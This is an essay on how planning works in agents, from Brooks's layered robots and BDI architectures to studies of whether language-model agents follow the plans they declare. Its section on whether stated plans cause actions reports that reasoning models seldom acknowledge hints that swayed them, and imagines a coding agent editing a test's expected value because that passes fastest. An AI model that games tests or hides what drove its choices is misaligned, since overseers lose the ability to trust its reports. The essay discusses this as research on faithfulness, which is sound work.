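Engineers had usually built robots as a chain of parts. One interpreted the sensor readings, the next updated a model of the world, a third planned, and a fourth turned the wheels. If any part failed, the robot did nothing useful. Brooks instead divided the work by activity. The lowest layer of his design keeps the robot from hitting things, using only its distance sensors and motors. The next layer makes the robot wander, and a third makes it head for distant places that look worth exploring. Each layer connects sensing to movement by itself, so the engineer can finish and test the first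 before starting on the second. A higher layer can replace some of the signals in a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running, so a robot exploring a corridor will still swerve when somebody steps in front of it.

No part of the robot holds a complete description of its surroundings, and the parts may hardly communicate. Herbert, a robot that Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built to collect empty drinks cans, worked like this. One set of behaviours drove the robot up to a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when the wheels had stopped turning. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so it would also have closed on a can that a person handed to Herbert.

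This design copes well with unexpected obstacles that the sensors can detect, but less well with anything out of their range, since a robot that only swerves away from obstacles can spend a long time in a dead end. A robot without a central model can still have a memory. Maja Matarić, another of Brooks's students, later built a layered robot that stored landmarks and found its way back to them.

### Directions to the subway

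Pengi and Brooks's robots did without plans, but people use them. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) tried to explain how, drawing on sociology that they credited Suchman with introducing to them. They contrasted two views of plans. In the first, a plan is a program that a simple mechanism carries out step by step, and all the intelligence goes into writing it. The second treats a plan as a communication, which the agent reads as people read directions and has to interpret in the situation at hand.

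Agre and Chapman objected to treating plans as programs. Such plans are very hard to compute, have to specify far too much detail, and go out of date. A mechanism that checks only whether the next step is still possible will miss many of the reasons to change course. Suppose you are going to the kitchen to fetch a pen. The check could detect a problem such as a closed kitchen door, but it would miss an opportunity such as a pen lying on a desk just outside the kitchen, because no step of the plan has failed. Agre and Chapman compared programs that replan only after a failure to drivers who change direction only after the car hits something.

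Their last objection is that a mechanism that automatically links the names in a plan to the things around the agent hides the work of finding those things. An instruction to put block A on block B is easy to follow if every block has a bar code. Finding the right car in a car park or the right turning on a motorway can take a lot of work, and almost any knowledge may help.

They illustrated the other view with a walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. They gave three people who did not know the area one sentence of directions: left out of the door, down to the end of the street, straight across Essex, left up the hill, first right. The directions did not mention that Essex Street had no sign at that junction, or that a fence forced walkers to detour briefly to the right before they could go left up the hill. Walkers also had to realise that a driveway and a car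 park they passed did not count as the "first right". All three people found the station.

Agre and Chapman also videotaped people playing arcade games in pairs. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left immediately. She might wait for the next doorway, or first turn right to kill a monster that would have shot her in the back. If there was no left turn but an obvious right one, she might turn right, assuming her partner had mixed up the words. Neither player regarded these responses as disobedience.

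Three walkers and some video games show that a plan can be much simpler than the activity it helps with, provided that its user is competent, though they can't show that all plans work like this. Engineers found that competence hard to build. A program that could follow the directions to the subway would have to handle fences, driveways and missing signs, and Agre and Chapman had no such program in 1988. They suggested that a harder version of Pengo might require Pengi to consult a plan in something like natural language. Chapman's doctoral thesis (1990) took a step in this direction with Sonja, a program that plays a video game and can use a person's instructions as it plays.

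### A table with a billion entries

An agent that has no plan and does not reason as it acts needs an existing rule that connects each situation to the right action. Marcel Schoppers coined the term "universal plan" for a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent could be in. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that such a rule would have to be impossibly large. He regarded Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes assigns a poor action.

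If an agent has *n* yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations. With 30 sensors, a table with one entry per situation would need 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 entries, and each additional sensor would double that number.

A circuit can be more compact than a table, because one part of it can serve many situations, so Ginsberg counted circuits too. If the agent only has to decide whether or not to act, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans. A circuit with *g* gates, each with two inputs and one of 16 possible types, can take at most

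16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1)

forms. Each circuit expresses only one plan, so *g* must be large enough to make this number at least as big as the number of plans. Ginsberg concluded that a typical universal plan needs a number of gates on the order of 2ⁿ. Working out the formula for 30 sensors gives about 20 million gates. That is some fifty times smaller than the table, but it still grows exponentially, and 40 sensors need about 15 billion.

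A designer can avoid the explosion by choosing convenient sensors. Ginsberg's example was a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson had written a compact universal plan for this task, but he had assumed one sensor that reports how much of the word is already in place and another that reports which block to move first. Ginsberg pointed out that if designers may assume any sensor they like, one of them could report "take action 1 now".

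Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary rules, and the rules agents need are not arbitrary. By the same argument, vision would be impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of dots in them. Real images and tasks have a structure that a designer can exploit. The count also assumes an agent without memory, whereas Pengi stores the positions of its markers.

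To prove the point, Chapman spent a day writing a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of lettered blocks. It uses the same kind of visual markers as Pengi:

1. Put a marker on the bottom block of the stack to be copied.
2. Find a block with the same letter and put a second marker on it.
3. If other blocks are on top of it, move them to the table one at a time.
4. Put the block in place on the new stack.
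5. Move the first marker up by one block. If it is now over empty space, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Chapman ran Blockhead with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, ways. Blockhead handles all of them correctly with a central circuit of 152 gates, because almost nothing about the arrangement matters at any one moment. For example, to dig out a block, the program doesn't need to identify the blocks on top of it.

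The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which finds a block with a given letter on request. Ginsberg could call this another convenient sensor, but Nilsson's sensors were useful only for spelling a word with blocks, while finding, following and comparing marked points would help with many tasks. Chapman also cited evidence that human vision has such operations. Reading letters was an exception, but he said one could use colours instead. So he refuted the claim that a system like Pengi must grow exponentially with its surroundings.

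Chapman did not answer another of Ginsberg's examples. Schoppers had imagined a baby who wanders about knocking down the blocks. A robot following a universal plan would keep fetching the stolen block and losing it again. A person would soon try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. Whether shutting the baby away is a good idea depends on whose baby it is and on much else that the designer of a block-stacking robot would never think to include. Chapman accepted that Pengi was blind to some kinds of novel situation and did not improve with practice. Ginsberg accepted that it might be practical to prepare for every reasonably likely event. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers 1989) treated the matter as an ordinary trade-off in which a designer uses more memory to save time. The remaining disagreement is about how often an agent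 will meet events that nobody prepared for, which surely differs between a video game and a house with a baby.

Pengi also has an advantage that few robots share, because it always sees the whole board. A robot of the same type carrying a parcel through an office building might find a cabinet blocking the main corridor and turn round to take the back corridor. The cabinet would then be behind it, where its sensors couldn't detect it. Since the main corridor is shorter and the robot would no longer sense anything blocking it, the robot would turn round again. To get past the cabinet, it must at least remember what it saw.

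### What a limited agent gains by committing itself

The second remedy came partly from philosophy. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman asked why people form intentions about the future. Thinking takes time, and the situation changes while people think, so they cannot wait until each moment arrives and then choose the best action from their beliefs and desires, as an agent with unlimited time to think could. They also need to coordinate what they do today with what they and other people will do tomorrow. If I decide on Monday to fly to Boston on Thursday, I can book a hotel there, and a friend can arrange to meet me.

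On Bratman's account, an intention has effects that a desire doesn't. It creates further problems to solve, since once I intend to be in Boston on Thursday, I have to work out how to get to the airport. It also rules out options. I can want to be in Boston and also want to attend a meeting in London that day, but I can't sensibly intend both, so if someone suggests the London meeting, I can dismiss it without comparing the two trips afresh. An intention also tends to persist, because reconsidering it every hour would lose the time that deciding was supposed to save.

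In Bratman's account, plans are partial. I can decide to go to Boston and wait until Thursday morning to choose a route to the airport, when I will know more about the traffic. Like Suchman, he allowed that people can act intentionally without a plan, for instance by catching an unexpected ball.

One objection to persistence is that it can make an agent miss a better option. Suppose the London meeting has become much more important since Monday, and I would change my mind if I thought about it, but I don't think about it. Bratman's answer was to judge the habit rather than the single case. A person who rarely reopens settled questions will sometimes make this mistake, but may do better over a lifetime than one who reopens them all. In 1988, he worked with David Israel and Martha Pollack to turn this idea into a design for a program. The program discards options that conflict with its current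 plans, but a second mechanism lets an option through if it seems important enough to justify reconsidering them.

### A delivery robot and a blocked corridor

At about the same time, engineers at SRI, where the robot Shakey had been built, were writing programs that stored beliefs, desires and intentions separately. *Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) describes the use of one to control a mobile robot. These programs became known as BDI agents.

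*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses the example of a system that schedules aircraft landings to explain why all three stores are necessary. The system needs beliefs because no single reading gives it the wind everywhere, so it has to keep earlier reports. It needs desires because it has several objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and keeping the runway busy, which may conflict. It needs intentions so that it can keep to its current course until there is a reason to reconsider. Decision theory would require it to choose again whenever the situation changed, but the wind might shift again while it was calculating. An ordinary computer program would run to the end once started, by which time its plan might be useless.

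Rao and Georgeff connect beliefs, desires and intentions with decision theory by splitting up a decision tree. Suppose a delivery robot can take either the main corridor, which is clear with probability 0.8, or the back corridor, which always takes 4 minutes. The main corridor takes 2 minutes if it is clear. If it is blocked, the robot has to turn back and the trip takes 6 minutes in total. Rao and Georgeff's method replaces the tree with two possible worlds, one with the main corridor clear and one with it blocked. The probabilities of the two worlds belong to the robot's beliefs, and the value of each outcome belongs to its desires. Its intentions contain only the best course of action. The main corridor takes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 minutes on average, so the robot intends to go that way.

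A practical BDI agent seldom calculates anything like this while it runs. Its programmer supplies a library of ready-made plans, each with a note of the event it responds to and the conditions under which it applies. The main loop, slightly simplified, is:

```
set up beliefs, desires and intentions
repeat
    options    := plans that fit the latest events and the beliefs
    chosen     := deliberate(options)
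    intentions := intentions + chosen
    carry out the next step of an intention
    read new events and update the beliefs
    drop intentions that have succeeded
    drop intentions that have become impossible
```

In the following invented run, the robot has to take a parcel to office 12 by noon. Its library has one plan for delivering parcels (collect the parcel, get to the office, hand it over) and two plans for getting to an office, one for each corridor.

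| Cycle | Latest event | Intentions after deliberating | Step carried out | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to deliver the parcel | Deliver the parcel | Collect the parcel | New belief: the parcel is on board |
| 2 | The next step is to get to office 12 | Deliver the parcel; take the main corridor | Start along the main corridor | New belief: a cabinet blocks it. The robot drops "take the main corridor" |
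| 3 | It still has to get to office 12 | Deliver the parcel; take the back corridor | Drive to the back corridor | A request arrives to fetch a letter from the mailroom |
| 4 | Request to fetch the letter | Deliver the parcel; take the back corridor; fetch the letter afterwards | Drive along the back corridor to office 12 | The robot drops "take the back corridor" because it has arrived |
| 5 | The next step is to hand over the parcel | Deliver the parcel; fetch the letter afterwards | Hand over the parcel | The robot drops "deliver the parcel" because it has succeeded |

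When the robot finds the cabinet in cycle 2, it gives up the route but keeps the intention to deliver the parcel, so it doesn't have to decide again whether the delivery is worth making. It also keeps the belief that the main corridor is blocked, which stops it from turning round once the cabinet is out of sight. In cycle 4, the intention to deliver the parcel rules out going back for the letter immediately, because the parcel would then be late. The robot therefore considers only fetching the letter after the delivery.

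The robot's behaviour depends on when its programmer allows it to give up an intention. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its intention, so it would keep trying to drive through the cabinet. A single-minded agent accepts changes in its beliefs, as the robot in the table does. An open-minded agent also accepts changes in its desires. If office 12 cancels the delivery during cycle 4, an open-minded robot will turn back, while a single-minded one will still deliver the parcel.

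### How often to reconsider

Neither Bratman's argument nor the loop settles how often an agent should stop to deliberate. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot and world for studying this question by experiment. The experimenter can control both the robot's habits and how the world changes. The robot scores by filling holes that appear and disappear on a grid. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way to deliberate depends largely on the environment.

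In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to test how often an agent should reconsider its plans. Their "bold" agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while their "cautious" agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed fast. Performance also depended on how much information the agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

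An example with invented numbers shows why the ranking reverses. Suppose the agent's target is always ten moves away, each move takes one second, and deliberating takes 0.2 seconds. A bold agent deliberates once and reaches the target in 10.2 seconds. A cautious agent deliberates before every move and takes 12 seconds. The target may vanish at any time, and the agent then needs a new one. The bold agent finds out only when it arrives. A third agent checks after each move whether the target is still there, and deliberates again only if it has gone. This check takes no time. The table gives the average number of targets each agent reaches in 100 seconds.

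| Chance each second that the target vanishes | Bold | Cautious | Deliberates only when the target has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 8.8 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| 5% | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

At 10 per cent, the target survives the bold agent's whole trip with probability 0.9^10.2, or about 0.34. The cautious agent is slower and succeeds in only 28 per cent of its attempts, but it abandons hopeless ones early, so its average attempt lasts 7.3 seconds instead of 10.2. If deliberating took a full second, the bold agent would win in every row, because the cautious one would spend half its time deliberating. The example ignores the possibility that a nearer target may appear on the way, which would favour the cautious agent.

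The third agent does at least as well as the others throughout, and clearly better when the world changes quickly. Rao and Georgeff hoped for this balance, but they had to assume that the agent can detect potentially significant changes instantly. This is easy in the example because only one kind of change matters. It is much harder in an office, where a cabinet in the corridor matters, and a fire alarm, a colleague who is going to office 12 anyway, or a note on the door might too. If an agent has to examine everything to decide whether to reconsider, that examination takes most of the effort of reconsidering.

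### How far the two designs answer Suchman

Pengi is a working example of Suchman's claim that purposeful action doesn't need a plan to generate it. But it has a fixed list of the circumstances that matter, since Agre and Chapman chose every feature of the board that the circuit could detect. Suchman had argued that people do not rely on such a list. Much of her book is also about how people make themselves understood, which Pengi doesn't have to do. Agre and Chapman's account of directions is closer to Suchman's view, because it treats a plan as a resource whose meaning the user works out on the spot, but it was mostly an account of people and not yet a design for a machine.

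BDI agents fit the weaker version of Suchman's claim, that plans leave details open. The delivery robot decides how to reach the office only when it has to, and it can abandon a route while still intending to deliver the parcel. But BDI agents fit her opponents' view rather than the stronger version of her claim, because the intention to deliver the parcel helps to cause nearly everything the robot does. Bratman gives a good reason for building an agent this way, which also applies to people: someone who has promised to deliver a parcel by noon behaves differently all morning because of the promise.

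At the lowest level, however, a BDI agent carries out its ready-made plans as programs. If the cabinet were on wheels, a person would probably push it aside. The robot's library has two plans for getting to an office and neither includes moving furniture, so it takes the long way round. If something blocks the back corridor as well, it gives up. Its programmer can add a plan for cabinets on wheels, just as the programmers of the 1970s could add a statement about shut doors. A robot with commitments and a few reflexes can do useful work in a building, as the parcel shows, so Chapman was too harsh when he predicted in 1989 that joining a planner to a reactive system would combine the worst features of both. But he was right that neither part supplies the sense that let the walkers in Boston see what their directions meant when they got to the fence.

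### A data structure called "belief"

The delivery robot has a store labelled "beliefs", and one of the entries is "the main corridor is blocked". The label doesn't show that the robot believes this, since the robot would behave in the same way if somebody renamed the store "X17". Rao and Georgeff use the word "beliefs" for whatever part of the program holds information about the surroundings, which could be a variable, a database or a set of logical formulas. Drew McDermott had warned his colleagues against reading too much into such labels in a 1976 essay on programs whose parts have names like UNDERSTAND. He advised them to replace these names with meaningless ones and see whether they still found the program impressive.

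Agre applied the same standard to his own work on Pengi. The phrase "the bee on the other side of this ice cube next to me" reminded the programmers what a certain wire did. He saw no reason to think Pengi understood the phrase, or that a planning program understood its more elaborate symbols any better.

On Dennett's view, we should ask whether attributing the belief helps to predict what the robot does, and to some extent it does. Someone who knows that the robot believes the main corridor is blocked can predict that it will take the back corridor on this delivery and the next, until it learns that the cabinet has gone. The entry in the store explains why the prediction works, and an engineer can confirm this by changing the entry and watching the robot change its route. The entry is more than a simple thermostat has, because it outlasts the reading that caused it and combines with different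 errands. But it falls well short of a person's belief, because it affects only the robot's choice between two corridors. A person who believed the corridor was blocked would also warn a colleague with a trolley, wonder who had left the cabinet there, and perhaps move it.

A stored entry may also have no effect on the robot's behaviour. Suppose that, because of a programming error, the routine for choosing a route never consults the store, and the robot takes the back corridor every time. Even if the store lists the main corridor as clear, that entry does not help anyone predict what the robot will do. Conversely, Pengi has no store of beliefs, but a spectator who supposes that it has noticed a bee lining up behind an ice cube can often predict that the penguin is about to get out of the way.

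## Written plans in language-model agents

A language-model agent can write a numbered plan and then act as if it had not, just as a robot may store beliefs that its route-finding routine never uses. How easily this happens depends on what the developer does with the plan.

The simplest agents have no separate plan. They run the basic tool loop, and the model writes a little reasoning before each request. Researchers call this design ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compare it with four kinds of planning:

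- *Fixed.* The model writes every step before the agent acts, and nobody changes the plan afterwards.
- *Revised.* The agent works through a task list. After each step the model reads the result and, if necessary, rewrites the steps that remain.
- *Hierarchical.* One call to the model divides the task into subgoals, and other calls work on them.
- *Search.* The model writes several plans, the agent tries each of them, and a judge picks the best trajectory.

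Whichever kind the developer chooses, the plan can go in one of two places, usually the prompt. Suppose the prompt for the coding agent with the failing date test contains a four-step plan: find the function, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the function, and run the tests. On every turn, the loop sends the model this plan along with the error messages and all the files the agent has opened. The loop doesn't record which step the agent has reached. The next action depends on the whole text, and the plan is a small and shrinking part of it. The agent also has to interpret the steps. The developer's failing test already reproduces the bug, so a sensible agent might count the second step as done. This is what Agre and Chapman meant by a plan as a communication, whether or not the developer intended it.

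Alternatively, the developer can build the plan into the loop that calls the model. An ordinary program then keeps the list of steps, gives the model one at a time, and decides when to move on. This fixes the order of the steps, but the model still has to interpret each one.

### How closely coding agents follow a plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do with a plan in the prompt. They used SWE-agent, which repairs real bugs in published software and can run on different language models. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. Four models worked on 497 bugs with this plan, with no plan, and with six altered versions of the plan. The study covers 21,120 runs, including those on a second, harder set of problems.

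Liu and colleagues labelled each action with its phase and scored each trajectory on three measures. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear at all. Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the right sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory together, so it falls when the agent does other kinds of thing. The overall score is

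compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

The table applies the formula to four simple trajectories.

| Trajectory | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All four in order, then run the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

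The agent in the last row loses marks for extra testing that most programmers would welcome, so a low score doesn't by itself mean bad work.

The four models differed in how they followed the standard plan. Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding, went through the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction when the fault was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but left out or reordered parts of it, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. When the program repeated the plan every five steps, average compliance was above 0.9 for Devstral-small, about 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3 and about 0.76 for GPT-5 mini. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.71 on the faults it repaired and 0.42 on the others.

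Successful trajectories followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. For GPT-5 mini they followed it slightly less closely, probably because it keeps to the plan on the problems it is most likely to fail. These correlations can't show whether following the plan helps. Removing the plan is a better test, and all four models repaired fewer faults without it. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which largely went through the same phases without instructions. It was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least, so a plan can evidently influence an agent that doesn't carry it out step by step.

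Altered plans had these effects:

| Change to the plan | What the agents did | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out reproduction | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still did it, but less consistently than with no plan | Fell for all four models |
| Leave out validation | DeepSeek-V3 changed little, since it often skipped validation anyway | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
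| Run the project's existing tests at the start and end | GPT-5 mini ran them first; Devstral-small waited until it had looked at the files | Small drops for these two, a larger one for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Patch before reproducing | Devstral-small went on reproducing first | Fell moderately for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, hardly changed for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the standard plan every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others stayed about the same | Rose across models |

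Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan, but part of their evidence is weak. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 produced tool requests in the wrong format on 349 faults, and the program eventually stopped it. But the same thing happened on 413 faults when the only change to the plan was an added request for a summary at the end, which can hardly make a plan bad for repairing code. DeepSeek-R1's failures are therefore better evidence that the model was fragile than that the missing step mattered. The results for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini support the conclusion better, because both models reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted reproduction, as if they had been told to skip that step.

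Each model also repaired some faults only when it had no plan, between 11 and 34 per model. Because a model can fail on one run and succeed on the next by chance, Liu and colleagues repeated the standard runs and kept only the faults with consistent results, which left between 4 and 16. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan had written a faulty test in the reproduction phase and then kept patching the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though they warn that it may have seen the answer in training.

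On the harder set of problems, compliance was 13 per cent lower on average, and agents often went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. But the models failed at most of these problems, so this comparison covers only 31 problems from the set.

### Agents that write their own plans

The coding agents in that study received their plan from a developer. Oota and colleagues instead let the model choose a kind of planning and write the plan itself, then checked whether a ReAct agent with the plan in its prompt carried out the steps in the declared order. They allowed extra actions between steps. They tested three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on two sets of web tasks, on the same kind of software repair, and on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent must find and move objects.

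The agents kept to the declared order in 22 to 27 per cent of household trajectories and 12 to 25 per cent of coding trajectories. On the two web sets, they did so in 28 to 45 per cent of trajectories for Mind2Web and 42 to 68 per cent for WebArena. They kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 31 per cent with six or seven, and 10 per cent with eight to ten.

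Oota and colleagues take this decline as a sign that agents increasingly deviate from longer plans. But a test that requires every step gets harder as plans get longer, even if the agent is equally reliable at each step. An agent that carries out each step in its place with probability 0.8 would preserve about 37 per cent of plans averaging four and a half steps (0.8⁴·⁵), 23 per cent at six and a half, and 13 per cent at nine. DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web are close to these figures. On the household tasks, Qwen3.6 fell from 37 per cent to 10 and then to 1. Constant reliability would not produce such a steep fall, so in that case the agent probably did deviate more from longer plans.

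These percentages also depend on what counts as carrying out a step. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 household trajectories and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people's agreement with each other was only 0.35, and the automatic checker's agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34. By contrast, when two members of Liu's team labelled 320 single actions as navigating, reproducing, patching or validating, a similar measure of their agreement with each other and the automatic labels was 0.99. Judging whether a whole trajectory followed a plan takes much more interpretation than identifying the type of a single action, as Suchman would have expected.

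In a further condition, a program enforced each kind of plan. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Task and model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed, enforced | Revised, enforced | Hierarchical, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 |
| Household, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 |
| Household, Gemma 4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
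| Coding, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 |
| Coding, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 |
| Coding, Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 |
| WebArena, Gemma 4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 |

A plan in the prompt made little difference in most rows. Enforcing the plan helped a lot on the household tasks, but on WebArena DeepSeek-V4 did worse with an enforced fixed plan than with no plan at all. The hierarchical agents did best in every row, but this may be more because each worker had a smaller job than because they kept to the plan. Search reached 91.8 per cent on the household tasks with DeepSeek-V4, but it had several attempts at each task. Giving ReAct three independent attempts and the same judge narrowed the gap, though search still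 had a clear advantage.

A language model rated the apparent quality of the household plans from 0 to 3, but its ratings barely predicted success. The correlation between rating and success did not exceed 0.19 for any kind of planning. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ordinary ReAct agent averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48 per cent of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91 per cent of the time. When the models chose which kind of planning to use for each task, they did no better than if their choices had been shuffled at random among the tasks.

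### Whether it deserves the name of planning

In classical planning, a sequence of actions is a valid plan only if the agent can perform each action in the state it has reached by then, and the final state satisfies the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, applied this standard to 50 tasks described in ordinary English. Each task also had a formal model, hidden from the language model, that specified preconditions and effects much as STRIPS does. Some tasks involved stacking blocks or delivering packages. Others involved assigning patients to hospital beds, which became dirty whenever a patient left.

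Four models tried every task in two ways. Offline, they had to write out a complete plan. Online, they acted one step at a time and could ask to see the current state whenever they liked, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. Every model did worse online, even though the budget of calls allowed an agent to request the full description, write the same plan it would have written offline and then carry it out. GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, completing 77.5 per cent of the solvable tasks offline, when it reasoned in writing first, and 40 per cent online.

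Impossible actions, rather than wrong goals, accounted for 89 per cent of failures offline and 84 per cent online. The agents were told to check the state when unsure, but they checked before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and they never checked in 58 per cent of the attempts in which they acted. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare them to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents. The comparison is too generous, because a bold agent has a complete plan and these agents did not.

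More elaborate methods didn't help. In one, the model explored and scored several partial plans. This used about 22 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as asking directly, and it lowered success for three of the four models. Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the agents recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts. Thirteen of those 32 came from one task, in which a robot with two grippers could never pick anything up.

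These results justify distrust of a plan that merely reads well. They are poor evidence about the best models of 2026, because the study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their cheaper versions, and excluded models trained to reason at length. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, one of the first such models, recognised 27 per cent of impossible block-stacking problems as impossible. The rule about impossible actions is also stricter than the conditions most agents work under. A coding agent that tries to open a missing file gets an error message and can try something else.

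### Whether the stated plan causes the action

When an agent does what its plan describes, the plan may have caused the action, or the agent may have written down what it was going to do anyway. Researchers have studied this mostly with single-answer questions, where written reasoning takes the place of the plan.

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to alter that reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes replacing it with dots or with reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. If the answer stays the same, the model had probably settled on it beforehand. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one step at a time and counts how often the answer changes. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, removing a step changed the answer less than 18 per cent of the time. For o4-mini, a model trained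 to reason, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. A low figure can understate how much the model depends on its reasoning. If two steps contain the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, although the model may need one of them.

Another method is to add a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and the experimenter can check whether the model mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were nonetheless much more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts.

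o4-mini's high score is consistent with the missing hints, because removing steps tests whether the text affects the answer, while planting a hint tests whether the text discloses everything that affected it. Suppose the coding agent writes "the expected value in this test is out of date, so I will change it", and changes it. If the developer deletes that sentence and reruns the agent from the same point, and the agent no longer makes the edit, the sentence helped cause the edit. She still doesn't know whether the agent wrote the sentence because the value looked out of date or because changing the test was the quickest way to pass.

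Written reasoning seems most likely to matter when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that support this, and one from 2026 in which models kept producing reasoning long after their answer was fixed. If the same holds for agents, a four-line plan for an easy repair may well have no effect on what the agent does. When an agent has sixty files to convert, a list of the ones it has finished is much more likely to guide its work, especially once the earlier steps no longer fit in the prompt.

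*From Plan to Action* tested whether plans cause agents' actions by altering the plans, with mixed results. GPT-5 mini ran the existing tests first when the plan put them first, so the plan caused that ordering. Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching even when the plan put patching first, so that habit had another cause, presumably training. However, a developer wrote these plans. Testing a plan that the agent wrote would require swapping it for a different one partway through and checking whether the later actions change.

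### A rhyme chosen before the line

A model may also plan without writing the plan down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Because the model outputs one word at a time, it could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

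Lindsey and colleagues examined the model through features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", this changed the probability of a different last word only if they did it at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, reports that in the same work, on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

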